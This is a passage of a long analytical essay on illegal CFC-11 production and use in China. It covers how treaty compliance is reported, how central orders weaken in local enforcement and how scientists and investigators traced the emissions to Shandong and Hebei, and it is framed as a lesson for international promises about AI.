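# Illegal CFC-11 emissions and the limits of central enforcement in China: what they imply for promises about AI

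## What China promised on CFC-11, and how Beijing's orders reach firms

CFC-11 (trichlorofluoromethane) is a gas that manufacturers once used as a cheap and effective blowing agent, the substance that forms the bubbles in insulating foam. It also destroys ozone and warms the climate. The molecule is stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light splits it and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can break up thousands of ozone molecules. Thinner ozone lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer and damages crops. Governments agreed to phase out CFC-11 and related chemicals in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which every country has since ratified.

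China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and agreed to stop producing CFCs by 2010. According to official figures, it did, and Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, describes a strong record of compliance. But in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2013. Much of the rise came from eastern China, where foam makers were using the gas illegally.

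Deliberate cheating by the Chinese government is a poor explanation for the broken treaty. A cheaper blowing agent for small foam workshops was worth very little to the state, which had a clean record to lose and had received more money under the treaty than any other country. The question is why violations continued for years when the government apparently wanted to comply and had a law to match the treaty. The answer matters for AI because if Beijing (China's central government) ever promises other countries that Chinese AI developers will respect some limit, a large number of firms will again have to keep a promise the government made.

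### What the treaty requires

The Protocol required industrialised countries to phase out CFCs by 1995 and gave developing countries, including China, until 2010. Industrialised countries also pay into a Multilateral Fund, and a company in a developing country that has to give up a controlled chemical can apply through its government for help with the cost of switching. Yang credits the treaty's success largely to the way it gave industry in both rich and poor countries a reason to switch. Yang also sees a weakness in this approach, because prices and regulations keep changing after the switch, and a firm may find it profitable to go back where monitoring is poor.

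Each government reports annually to the treaty's secretariat how much of each controlled chemical its firms produced, imported and exported. The limits apply to production and to "consumption", defined as production plus imports minus exports. Neither figure is based on measuring gas in the air. If a country's licensed plants make no CFC-11 and its customs officers record none, its reported consumption is zero, even if unlicensed workshops are making it. The treaty has no inspectors with the right to visit production sites. Yang reports that when the CFC-11 emissions came to light, one party to the treaty called it alarming that people outside the treaty's institutions had caught them.

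To carry out its commitments, China set up a National Leading Group for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, led by the environmental agency and including liaison officers from seventeen ministries and national agencies. The main regulator today is the Ministry of Ecology and Environment (MEE), which issues production quotas and requires firms to register. It coordinates regularly with the planning commission and the ministries of industry and commerce, because China exports these chemicals and Beijing wants the industry to stay competitive. These are all national bodies, but most of the officials who might inspect a foam workshop work for local governments.

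### From the ministry to the county

An order from the MEE goes to some thirty provincial governments, then to more than three hundred prefectures (a prefecture is typically a city together with the counties around it), and then to nearly three thousand counties. Each level has an environmental bureau that answers to two authorities. The bureau receives rules, technical standards and requests for reports through the ministry's line of command, but the government of its own province, city or county has traditionally set its budget, hired its staff and chosen its director. A county inspector who wants to close a polluting factory may therefore have the support of the law and the ministry but be opposed by the county government, which pays the inspector's salary.

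The local Communist Party secretary outranks the local government, sets the county's priorities, and represents its interests to the levels above and below. The secretary's aims depend a good deal on how promotion works. Under what scholars call one-level-down management, each level of the Party appoints and evaluates the leaders of the level directly below it, so the prefecture controls a county secretary's career. Every year the prefecture sets targets for things like growth, tax revenue or public order, and scores the county on the results. Some targets carry a veto, meaning that failure on one cancels good scores on the rest.

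This is a stronger system of control than the stories of wayward local officials would suggest. Edin (2003), in *State Capacity and Local Agent Control*, studied it through some 150 interviews, working mainly from two townships in the provinces of Jiangsu and Shandong. Superiors can get what they want from local officials on the matters they put at the top of the list. The trouble is with everything else, for which the same system offers little reward. (The fieldwork covered developed areas, so poorer counties may well differ.)

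O'Brien and Li (1999), in *Selective policy implementation in rural China*, asked how local officials tell the policies they must carry out from the ones they can safely ignore. The difference was largely whether superiors could count the results. Village and township officials pressed people to pay their taxes, accept cremation and practise birth control, all of which can be counted. The same officials ignored central rules against taking too much money from villagers or using force on them, and compliance with those rules is much harder to count. O'Brien and Li trace this to the institutions that manage officials' careers, which makes selective implementation harder to eliminate than if it came from laziness or corruption, because even an honest, ambitious official would do it.

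A ban on CFC-11 looks like an extreme case of a policy whose results nobody measures. China had officially phased out the gas by 2010, so there was no official yearly quantity to reduce and no reason for a prefecture to score its counties on it. A county leader who had inspectors search for CFC-11 would have earned no credit for it in the annual review.

### Why orders weaken on the way down

In the most influential general account of this process, fragmented authoritarianism, Chinese ministries and levels of government share authority and must bargain before anyone carries out an order. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed it in *Policy Making in China* (1988), and Lieberthal restated it in his introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992). He applied it to everything below the very peak of the system. Chinese agencies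 have ranks, and a ministry has the same rank as a province, so neither can command the other. A project that involves several of these bodies needs all of them to agree.

The economic reforms that began at the end of the 1970s weakened central control further. Local governments gained more say over their budgets and acquired funds outside the central budget, which made them less responsive to demands from above. Leaders became less inclined to purge or demote officials whose proposals lost, so officials argued for their proposals more boldly. Beijing also encouraged agencies to support themselves financially, which led them to defend their own interests more keenly. The result was bargaining, which Lieberthal defines as negotiation over resources among units that can each, in effect, veto the outcome.

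He cautioned that the thesis does not portray top leaders as helpless or localities as all-powerful. The evidence also came overwhelmingly from the economic agencies, one of the six groups into which he divided the Chinese state, because foreign scholars could interview their officials. Hardly any scholars had access to the security organs or the territorial Party secretaries, and none had regular access to serving ministers. The regulation of industrial chemicals is close to the area where the evidence is good. The main regulator of public AI services has roots in the propaganda system, where the original research was thinner, so it would be rash to assume that the same bargaining goes on there.

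The thesis has held up well as a description of how policy gets made, but Mertha (2009) made one large amendment. *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* accepted that a policy made at the centre grows more malleable as it passes to the agencies and regions that must enforce it, each with its own aims. But it argued that outsiders had also learned to shape policy to their own aims. It compared three disputes over hydropower projects and found officials from marginal agencies, journalists and non-governmental organisations working in the gaps between the big bureaucracies. In one dispute, the project was first presented as a way to develop western China's economy, until its opponents recast it as a threat to the country's cultural heritage, an irrigation system more than 2,000 years old. That gave the Cultural Relics Bureau, which had previously had no standing in the matter, a reason to join the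 dispute.

Mertha's amendment mostly doesn't apply to CFC-11. Dams and chimneys affect people who live nearby, but foam blown with CFC-11 harms nobody in the town where a firm makes it, and the damage comes later and is spread over the whole planet. It's hard to see who inside China would have had both the motive to campaign against it and the means to notice it. The organisation that eventually went looking for the gas in Chinese factories was foreign.

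Local leaders who know about a violation may choose to ignore it. Under local protectionism, officials shield firms from central rules because the firms bring tax, jobs or growth, which all count in the officials' annual review. This can happen without bribery. Officials have more reason to protect a steel mill with ten thousand workers than a foam workshop with twenty, which is too small to decide a county secretary's career. This is a reason to be cautious about blaming protectionism for every breach of central rules.

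The sociologist Zhou Xueguang described a further step, collusion among local governments. A prefecture is supposed to check on its counties, but when inspectors arrive from the province or from Beijing, a bad result counts against the prefecture too. Both levels therefore have a strong reason to cooperate, so the prefecture warns its counties and they agree on what the inspectors will find. If Zhou is right, extra layers of local supervision add much less assurance than they seem to.

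In a published comment on Zhou's work, O'Brien drew the further implication that Beijing announces more policies, and more ambitious ones, than can possibly be carried out, and that its system of rule depends on local officials ignoring many of them without punishment. On this reading, scholars who treat each ignored order as a breakdown take the centre's words too seriously. This is one reading among several, and it is hard to test because a government that is content to see a rule ignored will seldom say so. If it is right, a regulation on the books is poor evidence that Beijing intends to enforce it, which should concern any country that signs an agreement with China.

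When Beijing does intend to enforce a rule, it often uses campaign enforcement, a short, intense drive of inspections and punishment ordered from above, instead of steady routine supervision. For a few months, a campaign makes a neglected rule a top priority for every local leader. It draws inspectors from other work and makes bargaining dangerous, because the order clearly comes from people who can end a career. Beijing responded to the CFC-11 revelations this way, with two nationwide drives in 2018 and 2019. The approach is weak once a campaign ends, because inspectors return to their usual duties, priorities change, and a firm that closed at the right moment can reopen.

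### The case that Beijing has closed the gap

Much of this literature describes the China of the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s. Xi Jinping has pulled authority back to the centre since becoming Party leader in 2012, and there is a serious argument that the older picture is out of date. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (Japan Forum on International Relations, 2021) examines the question through military-civil fusion, one of the most ambitious industrial policies of recent years. The Forum notes that scholars widely accepted the fragmented authoritarianism thesis at least up to the administration of Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, which leaves open whether it still holds under Xi. Brødsgaard, a political scientist who has written on the same thesis, observes that Western scholars have long agreed both that some forces pull the Chinese state apart and that a strong Party-state holds it together.

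Beijing's main tool for enforcing environmental policy was the central environmental inspection. From 2016 it sent teams led by senior officials into the provinces to take complaints from the public and hold local leaders, including Party secretaries, responsible for what the teams found. The inspections were meant to counter protectionism and collusion, since the inspectors did not answer to the province and could damage its leaders' careers. Around the same time, Beijing began to transfer control of environmental monitoring and inspection below the provincial level from city and county governments to the provinces.

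China's progress on air pollution shows that the state is not too fragmented to enforce its own rules. VoxChina's *China's War on Pollution*, a review of the first five years of the government's drive for cleaner air, reports large falls in pollutants at ground stations and similar declines in satellite data. According to the review, the United States needed at least a decade and two significant recessions to achieve comparable percentage reductions after the Clean Air Act of 1970.

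But the timing suggests that recentralisation did not solve the problem in general, because illegal CFC-11 emissions were rising in the same years that the smog was clearing. The same leadership, working through the same bureaus, was reducing smog while apparently unaware of the CFC-11. Smog is visible and makes people angry, and by then the government had monitors all over the country measuring it and targets attached to the readings. CFC-11 is invisible, and there was no comparable public anger, monitoring network or set of targets for it. Recentralisation may well have narrowed the gap between order and action on the problems Beijing monitors, while doing little about others.

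### What Beijing can know

Lieberthal observed that shared values can partly replace checking, as when the leadership under Mao used massive indoctrination to keep officials faithful to its goals even where it lacked the information to check on them. By the late 1980s, most Western scholars thought officials shared few such values. A government in that position has to check on its officials, and China's has largely done so by asking for reports. Counties report to prefectures, prefectures to provinces and provinces to Beijing, and at every step officials send the figures by which their superiors will judge them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a boss depends on a subordinate who knows more and wants something different.

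Two studies have measured the distortion, both for air pollution. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the fact that China automated its air monitoring on different days in different cities. Local people had helped produce the figures until then, but the new monitors reported automatically. Weather, traffic and factory output do not all change on the day a new monitor starts running, so if reported pollution jumps that day, the most likely cause is that the earlier reports were wrong. Across 654 such before-and-after comparisons for PM10, a measure of coarse and fine dust, reported concentrations rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed up.

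If the automated readings are right, the old reports showed only about three quarters of the true level (1 divided by 1.35). Some of the jump could come from the change of equipment, though Greenstone and colleagues treat the earlier information as biased as well as imperfect. The distortion hid the problem from both the public and the central government. People responded to the new figures by searching online more often for face masks and air filters, so the earlier reports had probably left residents less protected than they would have chosen to be.

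Those monitors measured the air of whole cities, while Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, looked at individual plants. In July 2014 a stricter limit on sulphur dioxide took effect for existing coal-fired power plants. The permitted concentration in chimney gas fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most of the country, and to 50 in heavily polluted and populous "key regions". Instruments in the plants' chimneys recorded the concentration every hour and uploaded it to a public website. Karplus and colleagues compared these readings for 256 plants in Guangdong, Hubei, Shandong and Shanghai with readings from a NASA satellite, which plant managers could not alter.

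A satellite sees everything in an area at once, so for the comparison they kept only 35 plants that stood relatively alone, each with at least half of the coal-power capacity within 35 kilometres. In the regions with the milder limit the two sources told roughly the same story. The plants' own readings fell by 32.5 percent after the deadline and the satellite's by 20.8 percent. When Karplus and colleagues narrowed the sample to plants with at least 70 percent of the surrounding capacity, which removes more of the noise from neighbours, the two declines were nearly identical at about 27 percent. In the key regions the plants reported a fall of 51 percent. The satellite readings did not change at all. (These are logarithmic estimates, which overstate large falls; 51 on that scale is a cut of about 40 percent. The gap remains.)

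Karplus and colleagues think misreporting is plausible, and they have some evidence for it. Plants sometimes stopped reporting for a few weeks, saying that their pollution controls had broken down. In the key regions, reported compliance improved substantially after such a gap, while elsewhere it hardly changed. The penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit, so managers who couldn't meet the new standard had an incentive to falsify. Karplus and colleagues also tested other explanations. Nearby factories had not increased their emissions enough to hide a real improvement, and excluding the winter heating season from the analysis made no difference. They could not rule out another form of evasion, in which plants shifted production to dirtier boilers without monitoring instruments.

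The key-region finding rests on few plants, with 190 monthly observations against 711 in the other regions, and the margin of error on the reported fall is wide. Not everyone was lying, either. After the deadline, plants in the key regions met the new limit in only about half of the hours they reported, so they were openly uploading evidence of their own violations. Compliance was lowest among small plants under county governments. Protectionism would explain that, but so would old boilers that were expensive to fix.

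The comparison does suggest that reports become less reliable as compliance becomes more costly, which is when the centre most needs them. Beijing could at least discover the discrepancy in sulphur dioxide by comparing chimney instruments with satellite data, but it had neither for CFC-11. According to Yang, control of ozone-depleting chemicals relied far more on quotas and registration than on independent monitoring, although illegal users of a banned gas would not register.

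An order from Beijing can therefore fail for three different reasons. The central government may not care whether firms obey, having announced the rule only to satisfy an audience at home or abroad. Local governments may decline to cooperate because they value the firms more than the rule. Or the central government may not know about the violations, because nobody who knows has a reason to report them. These look the same from outside the country, since in each case the law is in place but the emissions continue. The differences should show once Beijing has been told publicly about the violations. If ignorance was the cause, effective action should follow fairly quickly. Local resistance should show up as orders that Beijing repeats year after year while the plants keep running, especially those that matter to a local budget. If Beijing lacks the will, there should be many announcements and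 little punishment.

These categories overlap. A government that punishes false data more lightly than pollution, or never pays for the instruments that would detect violations, is partly responsible for its own ignorance, and it can be hard to tell from the record whether that was policy or neglect. The test for CFC-11 came in 2018, when news of the emissions reached Beijing from scientists who had been measuring the air outside China.

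## How scientists and investigators traced the CFC-11

The first evidence came from air samples. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has measured CFC-11 for more than two decades at a dozen remote sites, from Alert in the Canadian Arctic to the South Pole. About once a week, when the wind blows from a clean direction, staff fill a pair of flasks and send them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. Half the sites also have an automatic instrument that takes several readings a day. Factory fumes have usually mixed with the surrounding air by the time they reach these sites, so the readings together show how much of a gas each hemisphere holds.

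Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the decline in the gas's atmospheric concentration had slowed by about half, from 2.1 parts per trillion a year in 2002–2012 to 1.0 between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They calculated that global emissions had risen from 54 gigagrams (Gg, a thousand tonnes each) a year in the decade to 2012 to 67 Gg a year in 2014–2016, an increase of 13 ± 5 Gg, or about a quarter. The production that governments reported under the treaty totalled 0.1 Gg in 2014.

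### From concentration to emissions

This is a top-down estimate, meaning that it starts from gas in the air and ignores what firms or governments report. The principle is simple. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys CFC-11 at a fairly steady rate, about 2 percent a year according to the Associated Press (2018), and little else removes it. Anyone who knows how much of the gas the atmosphere holds (its burden), and how fast that amount is changing, can work out how much people must be emitting:

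*emissions = yearly change in the burden + (burden ÷ lifetime)*

The lifetime of CFC-11 is the average time a molecule survives in the atmosphere, which Montzka and colleagues put at 57.5 years in their main calculation. The atmosphere contains roughly 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air, and a mole of CFC-11 weighs 137.4 grams. If the gas is evenly mixed, a concentration of one part per trillion therefore amounts to about 24.3 Gg, or 24,300 tonnes.

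| | 2002–2012 | mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration (parts per trillion) | about 247 | about 230 |
| Burden (Gg) | 6,000 | 5,590 |
| Destroyed each year: burden ÷ 57.5 (Gg) | 104 | 97 |
| Yearly change in the burden (Gg) | −51 | −24 |
| Emissions by this sum (Gg a year) | 53 | 73 |
| Published estimate (Gg a year) | 54 | 67 (for 2014–2016) |

The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was still falling in the later period, because sunlight destroyed more of the gas than people emitted. But it was falling by 27 Gg a year less than before. A drop in destruction accounts for 7 Gg of that difference, so emissions must have risen by about 20 Gg a year.

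The published rise is 13 Gg, and the gap has two causes. First, the rate of 1.0 parts per trillion comes from the two years when the decline was slowest, while the published estimate averages 2014 to 2016. Second, the calculation assumes even mixing, but CFC-11 is scarcer in the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it, so the true burden is somewhat smaller than calculated. Montzka and colleagues accounted for this with a three-box model, which has one box for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere, with air passing between them at set rates. A more detailed model with twelve boxes gave almost the same emissions.

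The assumed lifetime of CFC-11 affects the estimate of total emissions more than the estimate of their increase. The best estimate of the lifetime in the literature is 52 years, with a likely range of 43 to 67. Using 52 years in the simple calculation raises recent emissions from 73 to 83 Gg and earlier emissions from 53 to 64 Gg, so the increase hardly changes. Montzka and colleagues found that the whole range of lifetimes adds only about 1.5 Gg of uncertainty to their estimated increase of 13 Gg.

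### Leaks from old foam and changes in the wind

Emissions could have risen without anyone breaking the ban. In 2008, old insulation and equipment still held a bank of about 1,420 Gg of legally produced CFC-11, which was slowly leaking. The leakage may have sped up.

Leaks from the existing bank of CFC-11 are unlikely to explain the emissions. Emissions in 2008 were just under 4 percent of the bank. Without new production, leaks would have reduced the bank to about 1,030 Gg by 2015, and that year's emissions would have been more than 6 percent of it. Montzka and colleagues calculated that the leakage rate would have had to roughly double over fifteen years, with a sharp rise after 2012, and could think of no cause. Demolishing old buildings does release the gas, but experts expected those emissions to grow slowly. They should also have appeared first in the rich countries that used most of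 the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but measurements showed American emissions falling between 2008 and 2014. Factories can also make some CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, though Montzka and colleagues expected the amounts to be small and thought firms would capture most of the gas.

Projections had the decline of CFC-11 speeding up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002, as the bank of gas in old foam emptied and legal production ended, but the decline did not speed up. Either old foam was leaking faster than the projections assumed, or somebody was already making the gas illegally well before 2012. The 13 Gg is an increase over emissions in the decade after 2002, so it may not include all of the illegal gas.

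Changes in air circulation were harder to dismiss. If less air rises into the stratosphere for a few years, sunlight destroys less CFC-11, and its concentration falls more slowly even without new emissions. The strong El Niño of 2015 and 2016 made this a real possibility.

As one check for new emissions, scientists compared CFC-11 levels in the two hemispheres. Nearly all CFC-11 emissions come from the north, and the gas takes about a year to spread south, so new emissions raise levels more in the north at first. After 2012 the difference between north and south grew by half. Slower mixing across the equator could also have caused this, but the mixing time would have had to lengthen from 1.1 to 1.7 years, and measurements of two other industrial gases indicated that it had changed by no more than about 10 percent. Other long-lived gases also showed no change as large or as lasting as the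 slowdown in CFC-11's decline.

Montzka and colleagues also ran three-dimensional models of the atmosphere, driven by the weather of those years. When they held emissions at their 2012 level, the simulated concentration fell faster than the real one and the north–south difference did not grow. Weather alone could not explain the measurements, but it did explain part of them, because the models matched the observed decline better when the 2012 weather was repeated every year. Montzka and colleagues accepted that their estimate of the rise could be as much as 50 percent too high, which would leave 6 or 7 Gg a year instead of 13.

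The first clue to the location came from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, which receives some air from Asia in autumn. Since at least 2009, autumn samples with more HCFC-22, which eastern Asia emits in large quantities, had also contained more of the industrial solvent dichloromethane. From 2013, autumn samples with more HCFC-22 also contained more CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues scaled from China's known HCFC-22 emissions and estimated CFC-11 emissions of 30 to 40 Gg a year, which would be more than enough to account for the global rise. They presented this only as a rough exploration and said that they could not firmly identify the source from their data.

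### Undercover calls and a visit to Xingfu

Air samples collected in Hawaii cannot be used to identify the factory a gas came from. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a charity, began looking for factories using CFC-11 as soon as the paper came out. Its researchers posed as buyers and asked foam companies and their suppliers what they used as a blowing agent. Its first statement, *EIA Statement* (2018), appeared on 25 June, after it had given its evidence to the Chinese government, and the full report followed in July.

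The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Blowing It* reported that eighteen companies in ten provinces confirmed using CFC-11. Accounts differ on whether the agency asked 21 or 25 companies, but on either count most admitted using it. McLaughlin (2018), writing in the trade press on the day of the report, gave 21, while Global Insulation gave 25. UPI (2018) gave both figures, saying that the agency found 25 factories online and reached 21. The agency's Clare Perry later used 25. Perry (2019), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Illegal CFC-11 Use*, added that four of the companies made flexible foam and denied using the gas. Leaving out those four also gives 21, so the sources may be counting the same calls differently.

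The four foam factories that investigators visited in Hebei, the province around Beijing, were quite open about using CFC-11. Three said they used it in more than 90 percent of their products, and the fourth said 70 to 80 percent. Sellers said the gas came from small, secret plants in Hebei, Shandong and Inner Mongolia, some of which regularly changed location.

If customers prefer foam made with CFC-11, a salesman may exaggerate how much of it he sells. For its follow-up report, *Tip of the Iceberg*, the Environmental Investigation Agency sent foam samples from three of the companies to an independent laboratory. The samples from all three contained CFC-11, and the laboratory found neither HCFC-141b, the legal agent that had replaced it, nor a common newer substitute. So at least these three companies had told the truth about their foam. But all three were in one county, Dacheng in Hebei,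 and the tests cannot show what share of China's foam industry was using CFC-11.

That share is the weak point in the charity's boldest claim, that Chinese foam could explain most of the new emissions. The calculation in Perry's slides rests on the assumptions that China made 2.7 million tonnes of rigid foam in 2015, that 70 percent of it used CFC-11, and that the gas made up a tenth of the foam's weight, for a total of 189,000 tonnes of CFC-11. About a quarter of the gas escapes when workers spray foam on site, which was 11 percent of the market, and 5 percent escapes when other foam is made. Overall, about 7 percent of the gas, or roughly 13,600 tonnes, reaches the air during manufacture. Perry's average for 2014 to 2016 is 12,972 tonnes a year, almost exactly the 13,000 tonnes (13 Gg) that Montzka and colleagues had found.

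The match is weaker evidence than it looks. World production of CFC-11 peaked at around 400,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, so these assumptions imply that hidden Chinese workshops were making nearly half as much as the whole world did at its peak. They also imply that about 830,000 tonnes of new CFC-11 went into foam between 2013 and 2017. The secretariat, also assuming that foam was the cause, estimated that about 300,000 tonnes were added to the bank. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, far fewer foam makers used CFC-11 than the charity supposed, and more of each tonne escaped before the foam had set. Perry listed the share of firms using the gas, the size of the foam market and the rate of escape among the main uncertainties. The calculation shows that foam could have been the source of the emissions,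 but not how many firms were involved.

The New York Times published *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China* on the same day as the charity's first statement. The article used some of the charity's findings, but the newspaper also interviewed people in Xingfu, an industrial town in Shandong with about 1,700 businesses making cooking and refrigeration equipment. Small manufacturers there said that, until recently, they had widely used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. One of them, Zhang Wenbo, was explaining this in his office when four officials came in and ordered his refrigerator factory to close.

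The documents the newspaper collected are stronger evidence than its interviews because they were not written for a foreign reporter. According to a court verdict, a plant that the authorities shut in 2012 had made 1,100 tons of CFC-11 in eleven months. Industrial-scale illegal production therefore began before emissions rose, and it may partly explain why they did not fall as expected before 2012. Some experts remained doubtful. David Sherry, a British specialist who had worked in China, thought the amount of gas was too large to have appeared so suddenly. Hu Jianxin of Peking University, who advises Chinese policymakers, accepted that illegal production could contribute but said there might be other sources nobody had considered.

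### Running the wind backwards

To measure how much CFC-11 was coming from China, scientists needed instruments much closer than Hawaii. Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol, who had run the twelve-box model for the 2018 paper, led *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), which used readings from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. Both stations measure the air many times a day. They record a clean background level when the wind comes off the open ocean, but the concentration jumps for hours or days when the wind has crossed an industrial region.

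To find out where a jump came from, scientists run a computer model that releases thousands of imaginary particles from the station at the moment of the reading and uses weather records to move them backwards in time. The time the particles spend near the ground over each square of a map shows how much a tonne of gas released there would have raised the reading. Montzka and colleagues had done this for individual samples from Mauna Loa, going back thirty days.

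A single reading only narrows the search to the land upwind. But over several years a station collects thousands of readings, each with a different map because the wind changes. The amount by which a reading exceeds the background should equal the sum of each square's emissions multiplied by that square's influence on the reading. The scientists search for the emissions that best reproduce all the readings together. If air that has crossed Shandong is regularly high in CFC-11, and air that has crossed only Korea is not, the solution will put the source in Shandong. Errors in the weather records affect the estimated locations of emissions more than the estimated total, so an estimate for a whole region is more reliable than one for a single province.

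Rigby and colleagues found that eastern China emitted about 7 (±3) Gg more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the rise centred on Shandong and Hebei. Fountain and Buckley (2019) wrote in The New York Times that this confirmed what many scientists, environmental groups and policymakers had suspected. The undercover calls led to the same two provinces, to Xingfu in Shandong and Dacheng in Hebei. The callers had no atmospheric data from the two stations, and the wind models contained nothing about foam companies, so this agreement is the best evidence in the case. Paul Fraser, who co-wrote the study, told Scimex (2019) that the likely cause was new production of insulating foam for buildings.

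Seven Gg is a little over half of the global rise of 13 Gg. Both numbers have wide margins of error, and Rigby and colleagues put eastern China's share at 40 to 60 percent or more. They included "or more" because the Gosan and Hateruma stations mostly receive air from China's eastern provinces, and emissions from deeper inland seldom reach them in a form that the models can use. Sellers told the charity that some of the secret plants were in Inner Mongolia, which is largely out of range. Some of the ten provinces where companies admitted using the gas may be out of range too.

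Outside China, Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in emissions in the other countries of eastern Asia or anywhere else with suitable monitoring stations. Large parts of the world have no suitable station close enough to detect an increase, so the rest of the rise could have come from there. Some of it may still have been CFC-11 made in China. Foam makers often buy CFC-11 blended into a liquid ingredient called polyol, and one Dacheng company told the charity's investigators that exporting it this way avoided customs controls. Another said it had sold to North Korea and Mongolia. Foam made abroad with such a blend would leak CFC-11 there, and air measurements would show only where the gas escaped.

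If circulation accounted for half of the apparent rise, as Montzka and colleagues allowed, the true global increase was 6 or 7 Gg, and the increase from eastern China alone would explain it. The share from unknown locations could therefore be more than half of the rise or close to nothing, and only better monitoring in 2013 could have shown which.

### Five years

Global CFC-11 emissions began rising around 2013, but the world did not learn of it until May 2018. The journal's process took only six months of that time, starting in November 2017. Most of the delay came because it was hard to tell a real change from noise. NOAA's measurements put emissions at 51 Gg in 2012 and 59 Gg in 2013, but the second figure had a margin of error of about 5 Gg, so it proved little on its own. The jump to 69 Gg in 2014 was harder to ignore. Then in 2015 the trends of several gases shifted together, which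 suggested that the weather was the cause. It became clear that something was different about CFC-11 only in 2016, when the other gases steadied or fell back and CFC-11 did not. Locating the largest source took another year after publication, and by then the illegal trade had been running for at least six years.

All of this evidence came from outside the treaty's own checks. NOAA is a US government agency, the undercover callers worked for a charity, and the measurements at Gosan and Hateruma were part of a scientific project. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat itself credits scientists with alerting the world. The separation is not quite complete, because Montzka and Rigby later co-wrote the *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) for the treaty's scientific panel, but that panel advises governments and does not police them. According to IISD,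 which reports on environmental negotiations, governments responded to the discovery by asking the panel and its technical counterpart to explain the emissions, and asking one another to provide, by 1 March 2019, any monitoring data they had.

Parts of the Chinese government knew more about the illegal production than the treaty's institutions did. By 2015, Shandong province had shut fifteen illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical. The New York Times found a 2016 report by a Shandong environment office that described "quite vigorous illegal production" of CFC-11. A year later Shao Changying, an environment official in the province, wrote that the foam industry was still using a large volume of it. These officials knew about particular plants but had no way to count the ones they had missed. By Perry's count, authorities across China destroyed 84 tonnes of illegal CFC-11 between 2010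 and the middle of 2018, while annual emissions from the eastern provinces alone had risen by about 7,000 tonnes.

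## Why foam makers used CFC-11 and inspectors missed it

Foam makers used CFC-11 because it was cheap and made good foam. A company representative told the undercover callers that HCFC-141b, the legal blowing agent, cost about 1,000 yuan (roughly $150) a tonne more, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”*. Traders told the callers that foam makers chose CFC-11 for both price and quality, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*.

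The 1,000 yuan figure comes from a single seller, but a court case provides a rough check. Minghe, a company in Deqing county, Zhejiang, bought 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11 between August 2017 and June 2019, according to InforMEA's *被告单位德清明禾保温材料有限公司、被告人祁尔明污染环境案*, a summary of the judgment in a database of environmental law. At the seller's price difference, Minghe would have saved about 850,000 yuan. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China’s first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases* reports that the authorities later confiscated 1.4 million yuan of the company's profits, or about 1,650 yuan per tonne of CFC-11. Minghe might have made some of that profit with a legal agent too, but the two figures are at least of the same order of magnitude.

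### How the legal agent became expensive

HCFC-141b also damages the ozone layer, though less than CFC-11 does, so the Montreal Protocol phases it out too. China tightened its standards for fire resistance and energy efficiency in buildings in 2012 and began restricting HCFC-141b in 2013. According to Yang, the charity's hypothesis is that these changes together raised the price of HCFCs and led foam makers to return secretly to CFC-11. A workshop could switch back without much new equipment because the two chemicals boil at similar temperatures, about 24°C for CFC-11 and about 32°C for HCFC-141b.

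Larger firms were better placed to stop using HCFC-141b. From 2011 China signed 57 contracts for foam manufacturers to give it up, with priority for big firms that had money and technical skill, according to PUdaily's *China Accelerates Phase-out of HCFC-141b in Rigid Polyurethane Foam Applications*. The contracts eliminated 12,969 tonnes, an average of nearly 230 tonnes each, so giving big firms priority was a sensible way to cut tonnage quickly. But China had more than 3,500 foam-making units, by a Multilateral Fund count in Down To Earth's *How Chinese foam manufacturers are undermining the Montreal Protocol*, and most were low on the list. The main replacements were water and cyclopentane, a highly flammable hydrocarbon that factories need explosion-proof equipment to use safely. A small workshop therefore faced a rising price for the agent it knew and a large bill for the alternative.

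The squeeze of 2012 and 2013 can't explain how the illegal trade began, because modelling suggests that secret production was already under way. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) modelled how much secret production would account for the gas in the air. It estimated 10,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year worldwide between 2007 and 2012, and 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, according to UNEP's *CFC-11*. China had announced the end of CFC manufacture in July 2007, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*.

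If the panel's starting date is right, some foam makers may never have switched to HCFC-141b, and the new regulations enlarged a trade that already existed. The panel's estimates are global and do not show how much of the early production was Chinese. The firmest evidence that some of it was Chinese is the plant in Shandong that made about 1,100 tonnes before the authorities shut it in 2012.

### From carbon tetrachloride to the building site

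CFC-11 starts as carbon tetrachloride, a liquid that chemical plants produce as a by-product when they make related chemicals called chloromethanes. Hydrogen fluoride then replaces one of its four chlorine atoms with fluorine:

*CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F + HCl*

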